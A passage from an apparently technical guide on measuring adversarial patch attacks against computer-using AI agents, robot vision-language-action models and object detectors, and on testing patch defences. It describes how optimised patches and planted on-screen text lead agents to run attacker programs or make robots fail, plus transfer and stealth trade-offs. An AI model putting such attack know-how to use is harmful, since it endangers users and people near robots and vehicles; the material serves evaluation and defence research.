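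Patches optimised for one request and one screenshot always worked on that pair. With new requests on the same screenshot, they worked 57% to 100% of the time at temperature 0, but they never worked on new screenshots. Aichberger and colleagues then optimised each patch on 12 requests and 12 screenshots together and tested it on 12 new requests and 12 new screenshots. The ranges below cover both programs and, except in the last two rows, both places for the patch.

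| Test condition | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and screens used in optimisation | 100% | 90–93% |
| New requests and screens | 100% | 75–90% |
| New requests, screens and parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |
| New screens, reached in the middle of a task | 42–67% | 38–45% |
| A model not used in optimisation | 0% | 0% |

A tester who used only the original screenshot would have reported perfect success for an attack that failed as soon as an icon moved. Even the new screens were fairly similar to the old ones. The desktop icons changed position but never covered the patch, and the malicious post always came first in the social media feed.

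The last row comes from a separate patch, which the researchers optimised on three Llama 3.2 models at once. It worked in at least 91% of cases on all three. It never worked on a fourth, the 90-billion-parameter model without instruction training, even though one of the three was the instruction-trained version of that model.

### When every step has to work

Suppose an agent must complete four steps to carry out a harmful action: open a browser, select the address bar, type an address and press Enter. If each step succeeds 80% of the time and the steps are independent, the whole action succeeds 41% of the time (0.8⁴). But the steps may not be independent, as with the stretches of road in front of a stop sign, and the true rate could then be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

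The same arithmetic applies to tokens. Aichberger and colleagues stopped optimising a patch once every token of the chosen program had a probability of at least 99%. If each token had exactly 99%, a model sampling at temperature 1 would write all 33 tokens of the shorter program correctly 72% of the time, and all 52 of the longer one 59% of the time.

The agent must also come across the patch. In the mid-task test, the agent started from an empty desktop and had to find the social media site by itself. At temperature 1, it failed in four out of five runs. Once it was there, the patch for the memory program worked in 45% of cases on new screens. The chance that the agent would reach the site and the patch would work was therefore about 9%, although five runs are too few for a reliable estimate. At temperature 0, the agent reached the site, and the patch then worked in 67% of cases.

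Text similarity is a poor substitute for any of the four success conditions. If the model gets one token of the web address wrong, 51 of 52 tokens still match (98%), but the browser opens the wrong page or none. Another program might share few tokens with the target and still open the right page. Exact matching correctly counts the first case as a failure, but it would also reject the second, and it can't show whether the program worked once the agent ran it. To measure harm, a tester should let the agent run its program on an isolated computer and check whether the page opened or the memory filled up.

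### Per-step error on a robot arm

In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) tested patches on OpenVLA in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm handles household objects. LIBERO has four groups of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, and the researchers ran each task 50 times. They placed each patch where it would not cover the objects or the robot.

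They measured task failures and normalised action discrepancy (NAD). For each part of a movement, NAD divides the error by the largest error possible at that step, then averages the results. The table gives results for patches that targeted the three position values.

| Patch | NAD | Task failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.5% |
| Random noise | – | 28.3% |
| Makes the correct movement less probable | 11.4% | 99.5% |
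| Changes the direction of movement | 14.5% | 89.7% |
| Makes the position error as large as possible | 17.9% | 100% |

The patch with the smallest average error per step caused more failures than the one with the next smallest. The timing of an error can matter more than its size. Suppose a robot moves a cup in a run of 100 steps. If the gripper wrongly opens in one step and every other movement is correct, the average error is tiny, but the robot drops the cup. Errors of 5% at every step, in varying directions, produce a larger average but may cancel out.

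Wang and colleagues also tried to hold one of the seven values at zero throughout a run. The robot failed its task in 99.5% of runs when they targeted forward and backward movement, but in only 67.6% when they targeted one of the rotations. They suggest that many tasks don't need this rotation. The robot can therefore finish its task even when the attacker controls the chosen movement, so failure rate is the wrong measure for this goal.

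In a separate test of patches covering 3% to 10% of the image, larger patches caused more failures. On a real arm, a printed patch succeeded in over 43% of 100 trials across three kinds of task. The patch may not have caused all of these failures, since in the simulator the arm failed almost a quarter of the time without one.

Some of the other results are labelled "physical", but they also come from the simulator. The label means that the patches were optimised on a version of OpenVLA trained on recordings of real robots. Two later studies, *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) and *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026), use the label in the same way.

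### Five robot models and one patch

OpenVLA often fails even without a patch, which makes it a poor test subject by current standards. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that fail much less often without one. π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, are vision-language-action models. FastWAM, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy are world action models, which also learn to predict how a scene will change.

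The patch measured 25 cm by 25 cm and lay on the simulated table under an object the robot had to move. Liu and colleagues optimised it only on FastWAM performing LIBERO's Long tasks, so the attacks on the other four models are transfer attacks. They ran 400 trials per model and condition and reported success rates, which the table converts to failures.

| Model | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
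|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 4.5% | 37.8% | 67.5% |
| LaWAM | 1.0% | 7.8% | 63.3% |
| Cosmos Policy | 1.5% | 14.0% | 61.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3.8% | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 7.0% | 23.8% | 74.0% |

The patch clearly transferred. On LaWAM, it caused 55 percentage points more failures than a random patch of the same size in the same place. The difference was smallest on FastWAM, the model it came from, because almost any unfamiliar square disrupted FastWAM. On the Spatial tasks, FastWAM failed in 45% of trials with the random patch and 51% with the optimised one. A second version of the optimised patch caused slightly fewer failures on those tasks than the random patch.

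Failure rates also differed widely between groups of tasks, which the averages don't show. With the patch, Cosmos Policy failed in 93% of Object trials but only 26% of Spatial ones, although neither group was used to optimise the patch. A tester who checked only one new group could have concluded that the patch transfers almost perfectly or that it hardly transfers, depending on the group.

The patch's position mattered as much as its pattern. When Liu and colleagues moved the same patch to three other places on the table, LaWAM's failure rate was between 9% and 19%, so an attacker who can't place the patch under the right object would have a much weaker attack. Liu and colleagues also report that printed patches disrupted a real robot, but the main paper gives no success rates.

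### Choosing what goes wrong

In six of the Long tasks, the robot has to move two objects. Liu and colleagues put the patch under the second object to see whether the robot would still handle the first one correctly. In 300 runs across the five models, the robot completed the whole task 7 times. In 265 of the 293 failed runs, it had finished with the first object.

The attacker wanted the robot to mishandle only the second object, and the patch caused this in 265 of 300 runs (88%). For π0 alone, the rate was 68%. This is better evidence of control than a count of failures, but the attacker chose only which object the robot would mishandle, not how. A fairer comparison would also count how often the robot finishes with the first object when the patch lies under that object.

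Han and colleagues wanted a particular movement, such as standing still or moving forward. They built natural-looking patches with an image generator and used two measures. What they call the attack success rate is the share of runs in which the robot fails its task for any reason. Attack precision is the share of steps in which the robot makes the chosen movement:

AP = average over runs of (steps with the chosen movement) / (all steps in the run)

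Suppose the attacker wants the arm to stand still. In one run it freezes for 90 of 100 steps, and in another it swings wildly and knocks the object off the table. Both runs count as successes by the first measure, but AP is 90% for the first run and close to zero for the second. AP also needs its own baseline. If the arm normally moves forward in 30 of 100 steps, an attack meant to push it forward would have an AP of 30% even if it had no effect.

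In tests by Han and colleagues, an ordinary picture used as an unoptimised patch raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%. An earlier attack, which they adapted to work without access to the model's internals, reached 42.3%, so most of its apparent success did not come from optimisation. Their own attack under the same restriction reached 86.0%. On the Long tasks, however, its advantage over the ordinary picture was smaller, with a failure rate of 80% compared with 67%.

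When the attacker had full access to the model, the patch caused a failure rate of 77% when it covered 2% of the image and 99% when it covered 5%. A printed patch also made a real robot arm freeze during a task that involved putting bread in a basket. The arm resumed when the researchers removed the patch and froze again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch caused the freezing, but one task is too few to tell how often the attack works.

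### Why failures transfer better than exact outputs

The patch on the computer screen never worked on a model closely related to the ones it was made for, while one robot patch worked on four models that were not used to make it. The success conditions probably explain much of this difference, because the screen attack succeeds only if the agent writes one particular sequence of 33 tokens, while the robot attack succeeds if the robot fails its task in any way. The systems and patches also differ, so separating the two explanations would require scoring the same patch by both conditions.

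How well a patch transfers can also depend on how closely the two models are related. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, a patch built on OpenVLA reduced the success rate of one version of OpenVLA-OFT from 98.25% to 5.75%, while a patch built on the OpenVLA version trained on data from real robots reduced it to 40.25%. When Liu and colleagues used the same method to build a patch on FastWAM, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 66.25% of its tasks. The two studies placed their patches differently, so the comparison is imperfect, but a report of success on an "unseen" model should state what that model shares with the one used to build the patch.

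Attackers may also know less about the task than these studies assume. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), the attacker sees only the beginning of a robot's run and must use one fixed patch for the rest. The attack still significantly reduced task success in simulation and on real robots.

### How current the tested models are

Llama 3.2 Vision and the original OpenVLA date from 2024 and are outdated, and π0 is of the same generation. The high success rates that Aichberger and colleagues reported apply only to the Llama models they tested. Their patch didn't transfer even within the Llama 3.2 family, so these rates can't be used to estimate the risk for the commercial agents of 2026. They also don't show that those agents are safe, because an attacker might build a new patch for a newer model.

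The evidence for robots is more up to date. LaWAM and Cosmos Policy, both new in 2026, each failed in over 60% of trials with the patch. However, they are research models tested in a simulator, and a commercial robot may have safeguards that the simulator leaves out, such as speed limits or force sensors.

### Readable text

An attacker can also put readable text in the image. A sign that reads "leave all parcels here" might mislead a delivery robot, and a fake warning in a pop-up window might get an agent to click on it. Like a patch, the text occupies only part of the image. It works because the model interprets the words correctly and then treats them as an instruction from its user, whereas an optimised pattern exploits the strong effect that small details can have on a model's calculations.

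Aichberger and colleagues cite two studies of attacks that use readable text against computer-using agents. Zhang and colleagues found that pop-ups made agents much more likely to fail their tasks, and Evtimov and colleagues found that instructions written by people could mislead even agents built on the best models of the time. Readable text is likely to transfer between models more easily than a pixel pattern, because the attacker doesn't have to fit it to one model's internals. A model that reads better may even be easier to mislead, unless its developers have also taught it which text to ignore.

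The two attacks need different controls. A tester can compare an optimised pattern with a random one of the same size. For a sign, a better control is another sign with the same size and lettering but a harmless message. If both signs cause the same number of failures, the robot is reacting to an unfamiliar object rather than to the message.

Pixel patterns and written instructions also require different defenses. Blurring or recompressing a screenshot may weaken a fine pixel pattern, though Aichberger and colleagues warn that it could also make the agent less accurate. It won't remove a written instruction unless it makes all text of that size unreadable. A filter for suspicious instructions may catch the written one but will miss a pixel pattern, which contains no text.

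Aichberger and colleagues propose a separate checker that could limit the damage from both adversarial patterns and malicious sentences on the screen. It receives only the user's request and the agent's next action, not the screen. If the user asked for a timer and the agent is about to open an unknown website, the checker can stop it. The checker would be less useful when the harmful action resembles the requested one, such as a payment to the wrong account, because it can't compare the account with the one on the invoice.

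## Testing a printed patch across viewpoints and distances

Moving a patch a short way across a table, or moving the camera, can remove most of the patch's effect on a robot. A printed patch stuck on an object keeps the same pattern, but passing cameras see it from many distances and angles. A single success rate does not show which of these views the patch works from.

Testers can photograph a printed patch from many positions, but this takes a lot of time. Yan and colleagues printed a patch 24 cm square and ran 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle. With so few trials, an observed rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate from 27% to 73%, so small differences between neighbouring positions could easily be due to chance. Pasting the patch into stored photographs is quicker but less realistic, and a driving simulator gives full control of the camera but shows an invented place.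 *AdvScene* instead builds a three-dimensional copy of a real scene, puts one fixed patch in it and moves a virtual camera around.

### A copy of a real scene

The researchers first photograph the scene from many sides without the patch. From these photographs they build a model using 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as many soft-edged coloured blobs. Software can then draw the scene from new camera positions.

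Next they choose one view, called the anchor view, and optimise a flat patch on an object in it. The patch covers 20% of the object by default, and its pattern stays fixed after optimisation.

Putting this flat pattern into the model is the hard part, because the researchers have an attacked image from only one viewpoint, and many arrangements of blobs would look right from there. The patch might, for example, float in front of a sign and appear to slide off it as the virtual camera moves. They therefore recolour blobs already on the object's surface and add new ones for fine detail. They place the new blobs on a plane fitted to the surface and limit how far these can move from it. They also check from other viewpoints that nothing outside the patch has changed. The new blobs matter most for the pattern itself, since without them the average colour error inside the patch rose from 0.127 to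 0.333.

### The operational envelope and attack gain

The operational envelope is the set of viewing conditions in which the attack succeeds:

E = { θ ∈ Θ : S(θ) = 1 }

Here θ is one viewing condition, made up of the camera's position relative to the object, its orientation and its lens settings. Θ is the range of conditions considered, and S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds under θ and 0 if it fails.

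Nobody can render every condition, so the researchers sample them and sort the views into groups, such as all those from 1 to 3 metres away and 15 to 45 degrees to the side. For a group B, the success rate is

ASR_m(B) = (1/|B|) · Σ s(x)

where |B| is the number of views in the group, and s(x) is 1 if image x meets the attack's success condition. The subscript m gives the kind of image, with the patch (adv) or without it (benign). The attack gain is the difference between the two:

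AG(B) = ASR_adv(B) − ASR_benign(B)

Suppose a tester renders 100 views of a distant stop sign. A detector misses the sign in 60 of them with the patch and in 45 without it. The failure rate with the patch is 60%, but the attack gain is only 15 points, because most of those failures would have happened without it.

The gain is a net figure because a patch can also make an object easier to detect in some views. The table shows two ways to get the same 15-point gain.

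| Out of 100 views | Patch never helps the detector | Patch helps it in 20 views |
|---|---|---|
| Missed without the patch | 45 | 45 |
| Missed without the patch, found with it | 0 | 20 |
| Found without the patch, missed with it | 15 | 35 |
| Missed with the patch | 60 | 60 |
| Attack gain | 15 points | 15 points |
| Share of the 55 normally found that the patch hides | 27% | 64% |

A road authority needs the gain to know how many more signs cars will miss. The last row is more useful to an attacker who has picked a view where the detector normally finds the sign.

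### A vase, two light bulbs and a white square

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020), in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, used the same correction in a laboratory. They tried to hide a green vase from YOLOv2 with patches two inches wide, stuck to a sheet of Plexiglas between the camera and the vase. They varied the vase's distance from the sheet, the patch's position and the type of bulb, which gave 20 conditions, and recorded 500 frames in each. Their score is

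S(P) = average over conditions of (f₀ − f_P) / n

where f₀ and f_P are the numbers of vase detections without and with patch P, and n is the number of frames.

| What covers part of the view | Score |
|---|---|
| Optimised patch, combined training images, class and objectness scores | 0.536 |
| Optimised patch, ImageNet images, class and objectness scores | 0.424 |
| Plain white square | 0.241 |
| Optimised patch, ImageNet images, objectness score only | 0.135 |

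A square of white paper hid the vase better than one of the three optimised patches. In some conditions, covering part of the view helped the detector. When the vase was one inch behind the sheet under the LED bulb, YOLOv2 never found it without a patch but found it in all 500 frames with the white square, which gives a score of −1.

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero acknowledge that the score can't distinguish a weak patch from a detector that was already failing. In the LED condition just described, even a perfect patch would score zero. The attack gain has the same weakness, so a tester should also report how often the detector fails without the patch. Their score also counts detections instead of frames. In one condition the detector drew two boxes around the vase in nearly every frame, giving 955 detections in 500 frames. Capping that count at 500 would raise the second patch's score from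 0.424 to 0.469.

### Comparing rendered and real views

A rendered test is useful only if the patch behaves as it does in the real scene. *AdvScene* checked this with seven objects: three road signs, a binder, a book, an envelope and a laptop. The researchers printed each patch, attached it and photographed the scene from various positions, taking an average of about 305 images per scene. They then rendered the scene from the same positions and tested the targeted attack on a vision transformer with both sets of images.

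For comparison, they also warped the flat patch to fit each camera position and pasted it onto a render of the clean scene. The table gives success rates for the printed patch and the two simulations.

| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Flat pasting | *AdvScene* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0% |
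| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All views | All | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

The researchers define agreement as 1 minus the absolute difference between the simulated and real success rates. Over all views, agreement is 99.30% for *AdvScene* and 93.54% for flat pasting.

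Those two figures compare average success rates, which can hide errors on individual images. If a real patch worked only in the first half of a set of views and the rendered one only in the second half, both rates would be 50% and the agreement 100%, although every prediction was wrong. Similarly, flat pasting greatly overestimated success in close views from the side and underestimated it in distant ones, so the errors partly cancelled. The plain average of the eight groups' agreement scores is 93.7% for the three-dimensional method and 81.0% for flat pasting. The three-dimensional method scores lower on this measure than on the headline one, but its lead over flat pasting is wider.

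Flat pasting's most serious error was to predict a 60% success rate for close views from more than 45 degrees to the side, where the printed patch almost never worked. The researchers explain that a pasted patch still looks front-facing when a real one would be seen from the side. This can't be the whole explanation, because from 1 to 3 metres away the printed patch worked best at more than 45 degrees. The groups may contain different objects, which could explain part of the difference.

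Beyond 3 metres, the three-dimensional method overestimated success by 15 to 17 points, and flat pasting was more accurate. The researchers suggest that small errors in the model or the camera position matter more when the object fills few pixels. They limit their later conclusions to near and medium distances.

### Benchmarks made from real images

Two earlier projects used real photographs instead of a reconstructed scene, so each of their images shows only one viewpoint. For *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) printed 60 patches and gave them to 20 volunteers, who took 1,011 photographs of them in public places with their phones. The patches were designed for an appearing attack on three detectors, with target labels such as "apple", "person" and "suitcase". An attack counted as successful if the detector drew a box on the patch with a confidence above 0.30. For a targeted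 attack, the box also had to have the chosen label.

When the researchers pasted patches built on Faster R-CNN into other photographs, 50% produced the chosen label on that detector, compared with 17% of the printed patches in the volunteers' photographs. But the pasted patches covered 5% to 25% of the image, while the printed ones typically covered about 2%. Among patches covering less than 10% of the image, the printed ones did better, at 15% compared with 7%. Much of the apparent loss from printing therefore comes from the printed patches being smaller, at least for this detector.

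The photographs provide little evidence about steep angles, because only 15 show a patch from more than 45 degrees to the side. Nine of those 15 involve patches built on Faster R-CNN. None of the nine produced the chosen label, but this is compatible with a true rate of up to 34%. The rates for any wrong label also lack a control. Square patches often produced "kite", "TV" or "book" and round ones "umbrella" or "frisbee", so the detectors may have been responding partly to the card's shape and bright colours.

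To get far more images than volunteers could take, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, digitally added patches to 14,651 real road signs in street photographs, adjusting each patch to the sign's angle and lighting. They chose the rendering method by comparing rendered patches with printed ones in 44 pairs of photographs. The table gives the share of signs that each detector missed or misclassified when the attacker had full access to the detector.

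| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 18.5% | 14.1% |
| One, 10×10 inches | 15.4% | 33.7% | 32.0% |
| Two, 10×20 inches each | 50.0% | 72.8% | 62.8% |

The small patch raises the failure rate by 11 to 18 points. For YOLOF, more than half of the failures with that patch would have occurred without it. Hingun and colleagues also report an ASR calculated only on signs the detector found before the attack, as in the last row of the stop-sign example above.

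They compared this ASR with the one from a common shortcut, pasting a patched drawing of a sign into background photographs. In a version of the benchmark with 11 groups of signs, the small patch fooled Faster R-CNN on 73.1% of the drawn signs but only 39.2% of the real ones. The paper's text gives lower figures than its tables for some of these tests, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size. Lighting affected the ASR more than perspective did, and leaving out the lighting adjustment raised the ASR by 14 points for Faster R-CNN and 23 for YOLOF.

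These results don't show that road signs are safe. Each patch had to work on every sign of its class, and the attacker could build it from only a few images (five per class in the main benchmark). An attacker who tailors a patch to one sign could do better.

### Results from 87 scenes

*AdvScene* then tested patches in 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of videos that circle around everyday objects, and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs from the Waymo dataset. It varied nine properties of the view, including distance, direction, tilt and zoom. Each property took 91 values, with three slightly different renders per value, for 2,457 views per scene.

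In the object scenes, targeted attacks worked best near the anchor view and became much weaker as the camera moved away from it. Untargeted and hiding attacks worked over a wider range, but their gain also fell with larger changes in view. Rotating the camera about its line of sight had little effect, because this barely changes the size or shape of the patch in the image. Larger patches were stronger, but they and the small ones failed at similar distances and angles.

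The envelopes in the driving scenes were lopsided. A car passes a roadside sign on one side, so moving the camera one way may make the sign easier to see, while moving it the other way turns the sign edge-on or pushes it out of the picture. The envelope also differed between YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, so two detectors that look equally vulnerable in the anchor view may fail on different parts of the road.

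In these tests, patches optimised without EOT, which averages over random transformations, had almost no effect away from the anchor view. Adding strong changes of angle, position and scale during optimisation considerably widened the range of viewpoints and distances at which the patches worked, but adding only blur, noise or lower camera quality hardly helped. Even larger changes brought no consistent benefit.

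When moved to books in other scenes, a patch optimised for one book produced the target label hardly more often than no patch at all. These envelopes therefore describe patches tailored to one scene. A universal patch might be weaker in the anchor view but work in more scenes.

A patch's effect can also depend on its position in the image. In *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors*, Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022) optimised patches in the top left corner to hide people elsewhere in the picture. The most effective patch lowered YOLOv2's average precision for people by about 17 points when placed in that corner, but by only 4 points in the bottom right corner. These figures ignore any boxes on the patch itself.

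The rendered tests cover only flat patches on rigid surfaces in mostly static scenes, which excludes cases such as an adversarial T-shirt on a walking person. They also leave out changes in lighting, weather, motion blur and printing faults, although Hingun and colleagues found that lighting mattered more than perspective. The comparison with printed patches involved one classifier and no detector. The renders overestimated the attack's success beyond 3 metres, and a car usually sees a sign from much further away than that. A stop sign looks larger than a book at the same distance, so the error may start further away for signs, but nobody has measured where it starts.

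### Average, single view or unbroken stretch

To compare patches, a tester often has to reduce an envelope to one number. Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, proposed an average, the mean attack success over transformations (mAST):

mAST = (1/|C|) · Σ_c [ 1/(β − α) · ∫ S_c(φ) dφ ], with φ running from α to β

S_c(φ) is the success rate of a patch with target label c at viewing angle or distance φ. The formula averages this rate over the range from α to β, and then over the set C of target labels.

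In these tests, patches were digitally inserted into photographs, which ResNet-50 then classified. Some patches optimised only in an upright position succeeded almost every time when upright. But over a full circle of rotations in the image plane, even the five most effective target labels had an average mAST of only 0.08. Patches optimised over all rotations reached 0.81 for the five best labels. Optimisation helped less when the patch was turned away from the camera. Success fell steeply at about 60 degrees and was close to zero by 70 degrees in almost every case, even for patches optimised for such angles.

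The mAST depends on the range of angles the tester chooses. A patch that works 90% of the time up to 60 degrees on either side, and never at wider angles, scores 0.9 over that range but 0.6 if the tester extends the range to 90 degrees. The formula also weights every angle equally, whereas a camera in a corridor may film nearly everyone from the front.

An average across views suits an attacker who can't control the cameras and benefits from each failure, such as a vandal who wants to disrupt as many passing systems as possible. The tester should then weight each view by how often it occurs.

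An attacker who can choose the viewpoint, such as someone deciding where to stand in front of a door camera, needs only the view in which the patch works best. That view is the defender's worst case. Lennon and colleagues left the worst case to future work, and it is easy to overestimate. Suppose a patch succeeds half the time at every position, and a tester checks 91 positions with three independent images each. The patch will almost certainly succeed in all three images for at least one position, so the tester should check the apparent worst view again with new images. An intruder who must stay hidden throughout a walk past a camera is instead limited by the view in which the patch works least well.

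If an attack must work over part of a path, the tester should measure the longest unbroken stretch where it succeeds and record where that stretch lies. The location matters because a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph, for example, might need 15 metres to stop.

| Distance to the sign | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| 25–30 m | Hidden | Hidden |
| 20–25 m | Detected | Hidden |
| 15–20 m | Hidden | Hidden |
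| 10–15 m | Detected | Detected |
| 5–10 m | Hidden | Detected |
| 0–5 m | Detected | Detected |

Both patches hide the sign over half of the distance and have at least one perfect view. With patch A, the car detects the sign 25 metres away, and later gaps in detection don't matter if the car remembers signs. Patch B hides the sign for 15 metres without a break, until the car is too close to react in time. A tester could measure this difference by rendering a whole approach, in order, in a reconstructed scene. The published tests changed one property of the view at a time, but distance, angle and position change together in a real approach.

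### Patches that people notice

A patch also has to stay in place long enough to be useful. Enlarging it is one of the surest ways to make it work from more viewpoints and distances, but it also makes people more likely to notice it. Hingun and colleagues think even their smallest patch, 10 inches square, would likely draw attention on a road sign. Braunegg and colleagues describe a similar trade-off, in which patterns that keep working when the view changes tend to stand out more to people.

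Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, tried to get round this with large, partly transparent patches. They measure a patch's obtrusiveness as its average opacity:

PO = Σ M_ij / (h·w)

M_ij is the opacity of one pixel, from 0 for transparent to 1 for opaque, and h and w are the patch's height and width. The score doesn't depend on the patch's size, so an opaque postage stamp scores 1 while a sheet covering a whole wall at 20% opacity scores 0.2. Fendley and colleagues say they weren't measuring human perception.

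In the *AdvScene* tests, penalising large changes to pixel values hardly shrank the envelope, so a patch may not need the most garish colours to work. To find out whether people would overlook such a patch, a tester has to show it to people who don't know what to look for, in the place where it would hang and for as long as a passer-by would see it.

A patch's visibility to people matters most when it has to stay up for a long time in a well-maintained place. Suppose 100 cars pass a sign each day. A conspicuous patch fools 90% of them, but a road worker removes it after one day, so it fools 90 cars. A discreet patch fools 30% but stays up for 60 days, so it fools 1,800. An attacker who wants to affect as many cars as possible would do better with the discreet patch. For an attacker waiting for one particular car on the first afternoon, the conspicuous patch is three times as likely to work.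 Visibility matters even less on clothing, where loud patterns are normal, or in front of a camera whose footage nobody watches.

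## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Software can search each image for patches that people overlook and remove them before the detector runs. A good score on only patches made before the defence existed is weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who has studied how it works, because those patches were not designed to evade it.

### Three kinds of defence

The defences in this section are empirical, meaning the evidence for them comes from tests rather than proofs. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine of them, along with two that offer proofs, under the same conditions.

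The largest group of defences finds the patch and masks it. SAC uses a network trained to mark the pixels of a patch, and NAPGuard uses an object detector trained to draw boxes around patches. PAD looks for regions that don't fit their surroundings. Jedi looks for regions with high entropy, where pixel values are hard to predict. Zmask looks for unusually strong activity inside the neural network. The defence then fills the marked region, often with black.

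A second group of defences cleans the image. LGS smooths out abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. DIFFender uses an image generator to locate the patch and repaint that area. NutNet is trained to reconstruct only clean images, so a region it reconstructs badly is probably a patch.

The third approach is to change or retrain the model. Adyolo adds "patch" to the classes that a YOLO detector can report. Adversarial training also takes this approach, but without changing the classes.

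To make the comparison fair, Zheng and colleagues turned the output of Adyolo and LGS into masks and filled them like the others. The results therefore mainly show how well each method finds patches, and are little evidence about adversarial training. The choice of filling made little difference overall, although black worked better than grey.

### Results on 94,000 images

Zheng and colleagues built 94 patches using 13 attacks and 11 detectors, and applied each patch to 1,000 images. Eight of the attacks produced 88 of the patches, and those eight include three versions of T-SEA and two of another method, so the attacks are less varied than 13 separate methods would be. In the images for hiding attacks, every labelled person wears the patch.

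The table gives AP for people at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The first three columns of figures cover all 11 detectors, and "lowest" is the worst result for any combination of patch and detector. The last column shows an appearing attack on YOLOv2, where AP measures detections of people who aren't there, so a lower figure is better. The clean and appearing results come from the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*.

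| Defence | No patch | Hiding, mean | Hiding, lowest | Appearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.70 | 30.74 | – | 35.43 |
| NutNet | 89.41 | 76.53 | 55.79 | 0 |
| PAD | 91.41 | 76.12 | 40.99 | 0 |
| NAPGuard | 92.68 | 75.94 | 46.93 | 1.04 |
| LGS | 86.64 | 71.58 | 29.55 | 3.13 |
| Adyolo | 92.69 | 63.12 | 26.59 | 35.13 |
| SAC | 92.70 | 60.88 | 20.62 | 18.23 |
| Jedi | 87.86 | 58.85 | 18.96 | 19.26 |
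| Zmask | 90.99 | 56.71 | 6.43 | 6.50 |
| DIFFender | 86.55 | 56.23 | 11.98 | 6.72 |

The top three defences are within a point of one another on average. NutNet does best in the worst case, which matters if the attacker can choose the patch, but it lowers AP on clean images by about three points, while NAPGuard barely lowers it. If AP could be averaged over images, NutNet would beat NAPGuard only when at least 85% of images contained a patch.

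An average over detectors can also mislead someone who uses only one of them. YOLOv7 did better without NutNet, which lowered its AP from 95.58 to 87.20 on clean images and from 65.14 to 63.66 under attack.

Results for hiding attacks don't always carry over to appearing attacks. Adyolo doubled AP under hiding attacks but had almost no effect on false detections of people, because the detector still labelled the patch "person". Zheng and colleagues name Adyolo as the only defence that made the appearing attack more effective, but their own figures show that two others did so on SSD, another detector. AP for false detections of people rose from 2.99 without a defence to 7.01 with SAC and 12.58 with DIFFender. All these results come from one patch built on YOLOv2.

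### Finding the patch and finding the person

Some developers have judged a defence by how accurately it locates the patch, usually scored as the intersection over union (IoU) of the defence's mask and the true patch. Suppose a person fills 30,000 pixels of an image and wears a patch of 3,600 pixels. Suppose also that the detector can recognise the person if the head is visible and the patch no longer works.

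| What the mask covers | IoU with the patch | Person detected |
|---|---|---|
| The whole patch and 900 pixels of the head | 0.80 | No |
| 1,200 pixels in the middle of the patch, enough to break the pattern | 0.33 | Yes |
| The whole patch and 7,200 pixels of the wall behind | 0.33 | Yes |

The first mask matches the patch best but is the only one that fails. Even a perfect mask can fail if the patch is large, because it replaces most of the person with a black rectangle. This may explain why Zheng and colleagues found that defences located larger patches more accurately but restored detection less well. Larger patches can also be stronger attacks, which could also explain the weaker recovery.

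In their comparison, NAPGuard located patches far more accurately than any other method, but NutNet had the lowest ASR after defence, even though its masks were only average. The next table shows two of the attacks.

| Defence | T-SEA: mask IoU | T-SEA: AP restored | TC-EGA: mask IoU | TC-EGA: AP restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | 77.18% | 42.64 | 49.23% | 23.79 |
| PAD | 23.88% | 36.98 | 21.38% | 28.37 |
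| NutNet | 18.05% | 31.46 | 43.79% | 35.75 |
| Adyolo | 22.39% | 19.73 | 35.90% | 19.91 |
| SAC | 21.22% | 12.22 | 31.84% | 14.34 |
| DIFFender | 8.40% | 11.01 | 11.87% | 15.57 |

Zheng and colleagues don't report a correlation between the two measures, but one can be calculated from their table for five attacks. The rank correlation is between 0.43 and 0.83, depending on the attack, where 1 means that both measures rank the six defences in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. A defence with better masks tends to restore more detections, but the correlation is too weak to pick the best defence by its masks.

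They also conclude that AP for the attacked object agrees closely with defence performance. This is true almost by definition, since they define performance by whether the detector still finds that object.

There are also two ways to average mask IoU. Suppose a defence marks 9,000 pixels of a 10,000-pixel patch in one image and misses a 100-pixel patch in another, with no false pixels in either. Pooling the pixels of both images gives an IoU of 0.89, but averaging the two images' scores gives 0.45. Missing the small patch barely lowers the pooled score, though that patch may be on the most distant pedestrian.

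In a physical test, Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches at several distances and angles and in different light, producing 540 frames. PAD, one of the best defences in the digital test, did worse than many of the others because it tended to mistake people for patches and mask them out.

### Why old patches flatter a defence

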